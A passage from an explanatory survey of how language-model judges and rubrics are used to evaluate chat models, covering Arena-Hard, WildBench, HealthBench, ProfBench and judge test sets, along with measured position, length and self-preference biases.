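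Arena-Hard's official judge is Gemini 2.5 with style control, and GPT-4.1 is an alternative. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training models from feedback, argues against using GPT-4.1 because it gave OpenAI models the top seven places. GPT-4.1 also rated Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although Chatbot Arena ranked them 1st and 34th in September 2025. Gemini is not a neutral judge either. When Ayyagari compared judges on Arena-Hard, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, and all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini disagreed with the Claude judges on the order of roughly 8 to 13 of the 45 model pairs, though some answers had been cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have differed in how they treated those answers.

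The RLBFF paper also left out style control because it found the style-controlled scores impossible to reproduce. This is probably because the software estimates style effects from all models' verdicts together, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. AlpacaEval avoids this by fitting the length effect separately for each model.

Results vary even when the judge and the answers stay the same. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times on GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the hard prompts, using a fixed version of the judge and the setting meant to minimise randomness. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. These changes were much more common on prompts where the first verdicts had been close, and they mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about one point. That was still enough to rank the model 11th, 7th and 11th among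 28 models. Arena-Hard can separate models whose scores are far apart, but a difference of a few places on its leaderboard means little.

### How WildBench chooses its tasks

WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Lin and colleagues removed very short and very long requests, as well as conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only one conversation per device, so that no single user could supply many similar tasks.

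GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated each task's difficulty on a five-point scale. The team dropped tasks that all three models rated easy or very easy and sampled 1,500 of the rest, keeping the mix of subjects close to WildChat's. Human reviewers cut these to 1,024, using GPT-4 Turbo's short summaries of what each user wanted.

WildBench tasks average about 3,400 characters, including any earlier conversation, compared with 406 for Arena-Hard and 165 for AlpacaEval. One user asked for the full file structure for a realistic business simulation game. When a task includes earlier turns, every model gets the same recorded conversation, whereas in MT-Bench each model continues from its own first answer.

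WildBench's broader mix of subjects can produce a different ranking from AlpacaEval's. On AlpacaEval, a specially trained version of Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B. WildBench ranked the larger model higher. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on information and creative tasks, which are common in AlpacaEval.

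### A checklist for every task

WildBench's main novelty is that its judge prompt includes a checklist of 5 to 10 questions specific to each task. The team compiled these questions from suggestions by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and reviewed them by hand. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist asks whether the essay is long enough, whether it includes the data and the historical references, and whether its language is "beautiful and poetic". A program could check the length, but the question about language leaves as much to the judge's discretion as a general criterion would.

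WildBench instructs the judge to use the checklist as a guide, but not to limit its evaluation to it. The judge does not award points for each item. Removing the checklists lowered the correlation between WildBench's single-answer scores and Arena's ratings from 0.925 to 0.905, so the checklists seem to help a little.

WildBench has two scores, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge for both. For WB-Score, it reads one answer, lists strengths and weaknesses, and gives a grade S from 1 to 10. Unlike MT-Bench's prompt, this one explains the scale: 5 or 6, for example, means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors. The software then converts each grade to

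S′ = (S − 5) × 2

so that a barely acceptable answer scores 0, and averages the results. Lin and colleagues say this helps to tell models apart, but it doubles the uncertainty along with the differences, so separability stays the same.

WB-Reward is a pairwise comparison with five possible verdicts. A tested model gets 1 for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one, and −1 for a much worse one. A large win therefore counts twice as much as a small one, whereas in Arena-Hard it counts three times as much.

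WildBench compares each model with three baselines of different strengths: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. The final score is the average of the three results. On the leaderboard, which multiplies scores by 100, Claude 3 Opus scored −20.4 against GPT-4 Turbo, 34.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 46.3 against Llama 2 70B, for an average of 20.1. Llama 3 70B ranked slightly higher with an average of 21.0, although Opus had the higher WB-Score, 63.1 to 60.4.

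The three baselines are meant to make the result depend less on any one opponent, but using Claude 3 Haiku as the only baseline matched Arena's ratings about as well as using all three. *JudgeArena* (2026) extends the idea by comparing a new model's answers with answers from many earlier battles in a public arena. Its ratings differ from the human-based ones by 54 Elo points on average. If two models were that far apart, the higher-rated one would be expected to win about 58% of the time.

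To counter length bias, WildBench turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer. With K at 500, an answer of 2,900 characters that is judged slightly better than one of 2,300 gets a tie, but if it is judged "much better", it still wins. Users can choose their own K on the leaderboard. The rule is easier to understand than a regression, but it did little to improve WildBench's agreement with Chatbot Arena.

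### How closely WildBench matches Chatbot Arena

Lin and colleagues compared the benchmarks with Arena's ratings for difficult English requests. They mainly used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the ratings. It therefore depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

| Score | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 models | Spearman, all 14 models |
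|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, no length rule | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WB-Reward, K = 500 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |

WB-Reward did best on every measure. The claim that WB-Score beats the older benchmarks is based on the top six models. Over all 14 models, AlpacaEval has a higher Pearson correlation than WB-Score, and Arena-Hard has a higher Spearman correlation. With so few models, one or two changes in rank could reverse most of these differences. Lin and colleagues also did not report separability, the measure on which MT-Bench had failed despite its high correlation.

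### Language models at every stage

Both benchmarks start with real users' requests and use language models for most of the remaining steps. In Arena-Hard, GPT models choose the prompts, and in version 1 they also served as the baseline and the judge. In WildBench, GPT-4 Turbo helps to rate the tasks and write the checklists, serves as a baseline, and grades the answers. If it misinterprets a request, the error can enter the checklist, and the same model is unlikely to detect it when grading.

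LMSYS acknowledged that its judges may favour their own answers and that its prompts may reflect the models that selected them. It marked the GPT-4 Turbo scores on its leaderboard with a warning. As safeguards, WildBench uses models from two companies for the difficulty ratings and checklists, has people review the tasks and checklists, and requires the judge to explain its verdicts so that others can check them. Lin and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and found that the ranking hardly changed, so they recommend using a single judge to save money. LMSYS's experience with Claude on Arena-Hard suggests that the choice of judge will affect rankings more on some benchmarks.

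The best protection is the comparison with Chatbot Arena, where people vote without seeing a judge's opinion. This check is not fully independent, because the ratings Lin and colleagues used come from Arena's hard prompts category, and LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) labels prompts for that category by the same qualities as Arena-Hard. The comparison also tests only the final ranking, which can be correct even if a checklist omits something the user cared about.

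## How does grading with a rubric for each question work?

WildBench gives its judge a checklist for each task, but the judge returns one overall grade. Other benchmarks calculate the score directly from criteria written for each question. A general criterion such as "helpfulness" means different things for different questions. A proof needs a valid argument, while a reply to someone with chest pain may need to tell them to go to hospital. When each question has its own rubric, someone has decided what matters for that question before grading starts.

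### From twelve skills to a rubric for every item

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, divided the quality of an answer into 12 skills in four groups:

- **Logical thinking:** correctness, robustness and efficiency.
- **Background knowledge:** factuality and common sense.
- **Problem handling:** comprehension, insight, completeness and awareness of one's own limits.
- **User alignment:** conciseness, readability and harmlessness.

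For each of 1,740 questions, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most. When people checked a sample of 200 questions, they accepted 95% of its choices. The judge then scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each skill, using a description of every score. Questions that tested the same skill shared the same descriptions. Only the 89 hardest questions had their own criteria, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers edited.

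GPT-4 and human graders both scored answers to 200 questions. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.680 when GPT-4 used the skill rubrics and 0.641 when it gave a single overall score. Removing the descriptions of the scores from the rubrics lowered the correlation from 0.680 to 0.646, and removing the reference answer lowered it to 0.516. The reference answer therefore improved agreement with the human graders much more than the rubric did.

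In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a 13B judge to apply any rubric a user supplies. Each rubric has one criterion, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, and describes what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 also wrote 20 requests for each rubric. It then answered each request five times, once at each score, and wrote feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 graded answers for training.

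On 45 items, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The difference between Prometheus and GPT-4 means little with so few items, and the researchers had left out coding and mathematics, where GPT-4 was harder to match. On larger sets of questions from Vicuna, MT-Bench and FLASK, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's, while GPT-4's correlation with its own repeated scores was between 0.84 and 0.95. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because these questions were shorter and less detailed than the ones in the training data. Like the trained judges that followed PandaLM, a judge trained on rubrics can therefore still depend on the kind of request it has seen.

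In *The BiGGen Bench*, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the same format to a whole benchmark and tested 100 models with it. The benchmark covers nine capabilities, including planning, tool use and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and feel). Each of its 765 items has a reference answer and its own rubric, which describes five scores. The team wrote half the items by hand and had GPT-4 write the rest, using the first half as examples. Team members then checked items they had not written.

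GPT-4 Turbo's scores on BiGGen Bench had an average Pearson correlation of 0.623 with human scores. The correlation was lowest for theory of mind (0.478) and highest for keeping to supplied instructions and material (0.718). Scores given with a rubric for each question matched human scores better than scores given with MT-Bench's general criteria. FLASK's skill criteria, though more detailed than MT-Bench's, did worse, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues had found. The BiGGen team suspects that this is because FLASK's skills came first and its questions were chosen to fit them, so the criteria may direct the judge to the wrong qualities.

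### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. The tested model writes the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people deliberately looking for models' weaknesses. They cover several languages, and the users include clinicians and members of the public. Unlike WildBench's tasks, which are records of real use, these conversations only imitate it.

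OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. The conversations' themes include emergencies, uncertain symptoms and countries with different medical resources.

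Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good reply does, and negative ones describe faults. The judge reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or unmet. It repeats this for every criterion. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply has the fault. The score for one reply is

score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

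Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth +10 and +5, and a third worth −8 that penalises a fault. A reply that meets the first, misses the second and has the fault scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. Without the fault, it would score 10/15, or 67%. A reply that has the fault and meets neither of the other criteria scores −8/15, or −53%. HealthBench allows negative scores for single replies but limits the final average to between 0 and 100%.

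Inspect Evals illustrates the method with the example of a woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safe monitoring | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Recommends asking a professional about the dose | +4 |
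| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

A reply with all the good points and neither fault scores 22/22. If it also makes up a clinical fact, it scores 14/22, or 64%. A truthful reply that ignores the needles scores 16/22, or 73%. The penalty puts the truthful reply ahead, but the reply with the invented fact still keeps most of its points.

An average over 5,000 replies can also hide dangerous ones. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench's worst-case score is a third lower than the average, and that models remain unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

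### Does the HealthBench grader agree with physicians?

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that physicians had broadly agreed were important. The test used more than 60,000 examples, in which physicians had marked whether a reply met a criterion. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as a macro F1 of 0.709. This is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "unmet", so a judge can't do well by giving the same verdict every time. If replies met 70% of the criteria, a judge that always said "met" would have F1 scores of 0.82 and 0, which average 0.41.

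GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is a reasonable result for the judge, but it also reflects how much the physicians disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them. Differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. No physician marked the same case twice, so some of that variation may be individual physicians' inconsistency. The test also provides little evidence about the thousands of criteria that apply to only one conversation.

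Scores depend partly on which model is the judge. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench on 250 conversations with a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in the original paper, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.7%, compared with 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 still ranked between them, in the same order, but the gap between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 25 points to 12. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, of which the rerun used 250, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 2% to 20.5%. Sampling and a newer version of Gemini explain some of the differences, but probably not one that large. Reports of HealthBench scores should therefore name the judge.

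### Research reports and professional work

Several benchmarks soon applied the method to longer tasks. Sharma and colleagues tested "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) covers seven fields, including law, education and medicine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who wrote the criteria | Points per criterion | Top published score |
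|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | People with strong science or technical backgrounds | −5 to +5 | 67.7% (Gemini Deep Research) |
| ProfBench | 80 | About 2,450 | Professionals in each field | 1 to 4 | 65.9% (GPT-5) |
| XpertBench | 1,346 | About 17 per task | Models wrote drafts, experts revised them | 1 to 10 | 66.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The top scores are close together by coincidence, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, judges and points. The XpertBench figure covers only 245 of its tasks. Stronger models have since appeared.

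For ResearchRubrics, one person wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second revised them with the writer, and a third did a final review. They chose subjects they knew but were not specialists in each topic. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt. The score uses HealthBench's formula, except that a partly satisfied criterion can earn half its points. The judges' macro F1 against human graders was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only verdicts were "met" and "unmet", and between 0.53 and 0.57 when half credit was allowed. Some drop is expected with three verdicts instead of two, but people and models also seem to disagree about what counts as partial success.

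For ProfBench, 38 professionals wrote requests that they might give to a junior colleague, with 15 to 60 grading criteria for each. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and were not allowed to use language models. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. The judge sees only the answer and one criterion, not the original request, so each criterion has to make sense on its own.

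Two more experts per field then re-graded 1,127 of ProfBench's verdicts. The experts agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912, compared with about 0.5 for the experts who checked Chatbot Arena votes. People can evidently agree on whether an answer contains a particular fact much more easily than on which of two answers is better. But the experts judged only whether each answer met the criteria, so their agreement does not show that these were the right criteria.

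XpertBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge and gives it another model's answer that experts have already marked, along with their reasons for the marks. The judge agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which would mean 76% agreement if there were no ties. ByteDance describes XpertBench as larger than $OneMillion-Bench, another collection of professional tasks.

Rubrics are now also used to grade agents that work with files and software. *ShellBench* (2026) lists APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, and MKA, which has 200 professional tasks and 14,284 weighted criteria. MKA averages about 71 criteria per task, seven times as many as HealthBench.

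### What rubrics add, and what they cost

A rubric lets readers check a verdict. If a report loses five points for leaving out a cost estimate, anyone can look for the estimate. Rubrics also show where models fail, which a single grade from 1 to 10 would not. Sharma and colleagues found that about half of the agents' failures involved unstated requirements or connecting information from several sources.

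Experts can also use a rubric to supply knowledge that the judge lacks. One ProfBench task asks for a memo on a fund that borrows money on financial markets to pay for vaccines. One criterion requires the memo to say that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A judge can check for this point even if it couldn't have come up with it. This may be why gpt-oss-120b, an open model, did so well as a judge. Wang and colleagues found that it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall result in that role at under 2% of the cost.

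The writing costs much more than the judging. ProfBench's 80 tasks took professionals 10 to 20 hours each, or roughly 800 to 1,600 hours in total, while a full test of its judge cost $0.70. Running the tested models adds to the cost. Wang and colleagues put one round of HealthBench with o3 at up to $300, compared with $48 for ProfBench.

No rubric can list everything that matters. An answer gets no credit for a good idea that the rubric's writer did not foresee, and it may lose no points for an unforeseen mistake. Mistakes are more likely to go unpenalised in ProfBench and XpertBench, which give no negative points. An invented figure lowers the score there only if it causes the answer to miss a positive criterion.

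The number of points for each criterion is also a matter of judgement. In the diabetes example, a reply that omits only the fear of needles scores 73%, and one that omits only the monitoring instructions scores 68%. If the physician had given needles 8 points and monitoring 5, which also looks defensible, the scores would be 64% and 77%, reversing the ranking.

The number of points given to each criterion can greatly affect the result. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three people grade Korean school essays with a 16-criterion rubric worth 100 points. Essays by language models averaged 18.35 points more than essays by students. Spelling and a suitable tone accounted for 8.19 points of that gap, and almost all of the models' essays received full marks on both. Halving the points for those two criteria would have cut the gap by about four points.

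ResearchRubrics labels criteria worth 4 or 5 points as mandatory, but its scoring formula treats them like any other criteria. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a score of 60% could mean that a report has dangerous gaps or that it only lacks polish. A benchmark could instead fail any answer that misses a mandatory criterion, or report those criteria separately.

Rubrics can also reward unnecessary additions, because a model that includes every possible warning, exception and side issue will meet more criteria, even if the reader wanted two sentences. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. As on AlpacaEval, the longer answers probably deserved part of this advantage. ProfBench found a smaller effect when it changed GPT-5's verbosity setting, with answers about 31% shorter scoring only 3 points lower.

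On HealthBench, physicians who answered without AI scored 13%, while the best models of April 2025 averaged 49%. Physicians who could see those models' replies when writing their own scored 48%. The models may well have given fuller advice, but a busy doctor also has little reason to write down everything a rubric might include. Completeness makes up 39% of the criteria, so a brief, sensible reply can lose many points.

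### Can models write the rubrics?

Having a model write the criteria would remove most of the cost, but so far the results are usually worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. In another experiment, simply asking a model for a rubric lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. A bad rubric can be worse than none, presumably because it draws the judge's attention away from the error.

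Rewriting good criteria can make them less effective. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add detail to their human-written criteria, the judges' macro F1 fell by about 20 points, for example from 0.760 to 0.564. The researchers think the model's additions changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Adding a few short examples by hand raised macro F1 by one to three points.

Rewriting a rubric can also improve agreement between judges without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way to clarify rubrics without human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

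A rubric written by a model may also favour that model's own answers. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark of research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored over 97%, by far the best result. In XpertBench, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to draft the rubrics and judged the answers, yet came last of 14 models with 38.2%. Experts had revised the drafts and given the judge marked examples, which may have limited the bias. Its low rank may also reflect the fact that most of the other models were newer.

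Models also tend to write too many criteria. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly removed criteria from model-written rubrics and retrained a judge on the rest. The judge originally chose the better of two answers about 95.7% of the time, and its accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. Redundant criteria do little harm when the judge only picks the better answer, but they matter more in a points system, where two criteria that reward the same thing count it twice.

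Models write better criteria when they have example answers to compare. Liu and colleagues had a model compare a preferred answer with a rejected one and quote evidence for the differences before writing criteria. An 8B judge given the resulting rubrics averaged 85.8% on three tests without further training, ahead of a 32B rubric-based judge at 83.5%. The method requires pairs of answers with a known winner, which a new benchmark may not have.

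*RubricRAG* (2026) gives the model human-written rubrics from similar questions as examples. The resulting scores were closer to those from human rubrics than when the model had general examples or none. ResearchQA, which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, takes many of its criteria from survey articles by experts. This let it cover 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question. Both methods reuse what experts have already written, so they work best in fields where such material exists.

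For XpertBench, a model drafts the criteria and experts revise them. This saves time, but a reviewer who starts from a draft may overlook what it leaves out. Sharma and colleagues had people write their criteria from scratch for this reason. Nobody has yet compared the two procedures on the same XpertBench tasks, so it is unclear how much the drafts reduce quality.

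## How accurate are the judges, and which biases distort them?

A judge with a good rubric can still prefer an answer for a bad reason. It may favour the answer that comes first (position bias), the longer answer whatever its quality (length bias), or an answer that it or a related model wrote (self-preference). It may also fail to detect that an answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 for these problems in 2023.

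### The tests of 2023

To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the changed verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 also favoured the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer instead.

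This was a hard test, because even people couldn't tell some of the pairs apart. Position could matter much less when the answers came from different models. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Position bias therefore distorts close comparisons most, and these are often the ones a developer cares about.

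To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, then put the reworded items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of trials, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. In one case, GPT-3.5 praised the padding as "a more comprehensive explanation". All three judges called a tie when two answers were identical, so they could recognise exact repetition, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 usually missed repetition that had been reworded.

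When grading mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers even to some problems it could solve. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced these failures from 14 of 20 trials to 6.

In one of the remaining failures, GPT-4 judged two assistants' answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. x must lie between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4, and there are 19 of them. One assistant answered 19. The other found the correct range but miscounted and answered 20. The researchers had told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself first, but it copied the second assistant's working, including the mistake, and declared 20 correct. When they asked it the same question without showing it the assistants' answers, it replied 19.

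They therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt and then gave it that solution as a reference answer. This reduced the failures to 3.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own answers was inconclusive. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data.

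### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of verdicts. AlpacaEval instead judges each pair once, in random order. Over many questions the bias largely cancels out, but each individual verdict is as biased as before.

Swapping also discards information, because each reversed pair becomes a tie even if the judge slightly preferred one answer and position outweighed that preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of older open models and found that 55.4% of pairs got opposite verdicts in the two orders. A judge that chose at random would reverse itself on half the pairs, so a rate above 50% means that position was deciding verdicts.

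Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three worked examples to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompt cost four times as much and did not make GPT-4 agree with people more often. With GPT-3.5, the examples moved the bias from the first answer to the second.

Reference answers need a question with a checkable solution and someone to write that solution correctly. GPT-4 often failed to write correct solutions for MT-Bench. Even a correct reference can mislead a strong judge. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade the steps that AI agents planned when using software tools, and compared their grades with those of a program. Showing the judges the correct steps lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that these two judges relied too heavily on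 the reference.

As the requests became harder, the judges' accuracy fell one and a half times as fast without references as with them. Without references, all six judges, whatever their size, were between 77% and 82% accurate on the hardest requests. Asking the judges to reason step by step, which had helped GPT-4 with mathematics in 2023, added at most 0.3 points.

A third remedy is a panel, in which several models judge each answer and the majority decides. The cost rises with every member, and the benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from May 2026, tested nine judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

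effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Choosing more varied judges may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges.

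### What the test sets count as correct

Human votes are a reasonable standard for questions of taste, but people can prefer a wrong answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that a judge check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. The main test sets for judges cover different parts of this sequence of checks.

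LLMBar, on which PandaLM did worse than guessing, covers the first step, following instructions. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77% on its hardest pairs.

*RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Some pairs come from LLMBar. Others come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and people checked their labels. In the coding pairs, one program works and the other has a bug. In the safety pairs, the right answer may be to refuse or to comply. A single RewardBench score therefore combines preference, correctness and policy on refusals.

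RewardBench scores have risen from 66.6% for JudgeLM-33B to between 82.9% and 95.6% for 21 general models in spring 2026, which leaves little room to distinguish the best models. The test's designers intended it mainly for reward models, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse assistants.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by offering one correct answer and three wrong ones for most questions, so guessing scores 25% on those. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. The test has six parts, each with its own definition of a correct answer.

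| Part | Prompts | The correct answer | Source of the label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two language models agree | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program and a manual check | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Has the right solution | Majority vote and a manual check | 89.8% |
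| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as a rubric requires | GPT-4o with a rubric and a manual check | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual request, not an altered version | The way the team generated the answers | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | A manual check | 81.1% |

In the last part, ties, a judge must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. The overall score is the plain average of the six parts, regardless of their size, so a question in the ties part counts almost five times as much as one in the focus part.

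The factuality labels are the weakest. The team kept an answer's label if two language models agreed on it, and checked only some examples by hand. If both models made the same factual error, the test would count a judge's correct verdict as a mistake.

The best overall score in 2025 was 84.1%, from a small reward model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Newer models do better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives each of its judges two scores on RB2, presumably RewardBench 2. Kimi-K3 scored 94.4% and 93.7%, and Gemma-4-31B scored 94.0% and 94.7%.

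JudgeBench concentrates on correctness. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known solutions several times each. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge gets little help from their style, and self-preference should not favour either one. However, GPT-4o is at a disadvantage as a judge, because the questions are ones that it in particular found difficult.

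In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, while GPT-4o scored 66.7%.

The 2026 scores come from a more lenient procedure than the original, using only one order and leaving out ties. The original procedure judges each pair in both orders and counts a changed verdict as an error. The difference matters little for the two leaders, which changed their verdicts on only about 2% of pairs in a separate test. *JudgeProfile* reports 93.5% and 80.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% and 87.0% for Qwen 3.6-27B. All its JudgeBench scores are multiples of 1/154, so they probably cover only the 154 general knowledge pairs.

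The best judges have therefore largely overcome the failure to spot wrong answers that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023, at least on questions this difficult. Weaker and cheaper judges still have this problem. For example, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, scored 69.6% on JudgeBench, close to GPT-4o's score.

### The study of 21 judges

The spring 2026 scores for the 21 models come from a study Norman and colleagues published in June. They ran judges from nine companies on 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench and on JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning to make the judges comparable, so some judges might do better in normal use.

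The table shows six of the judges. Position bias is how far the judge's rate of choosing the first answer on MT-Bench was from 50%, so 0.10 means it chose one position 60% of the time. The last column shows how often the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
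| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.038 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.004 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 25.3% |
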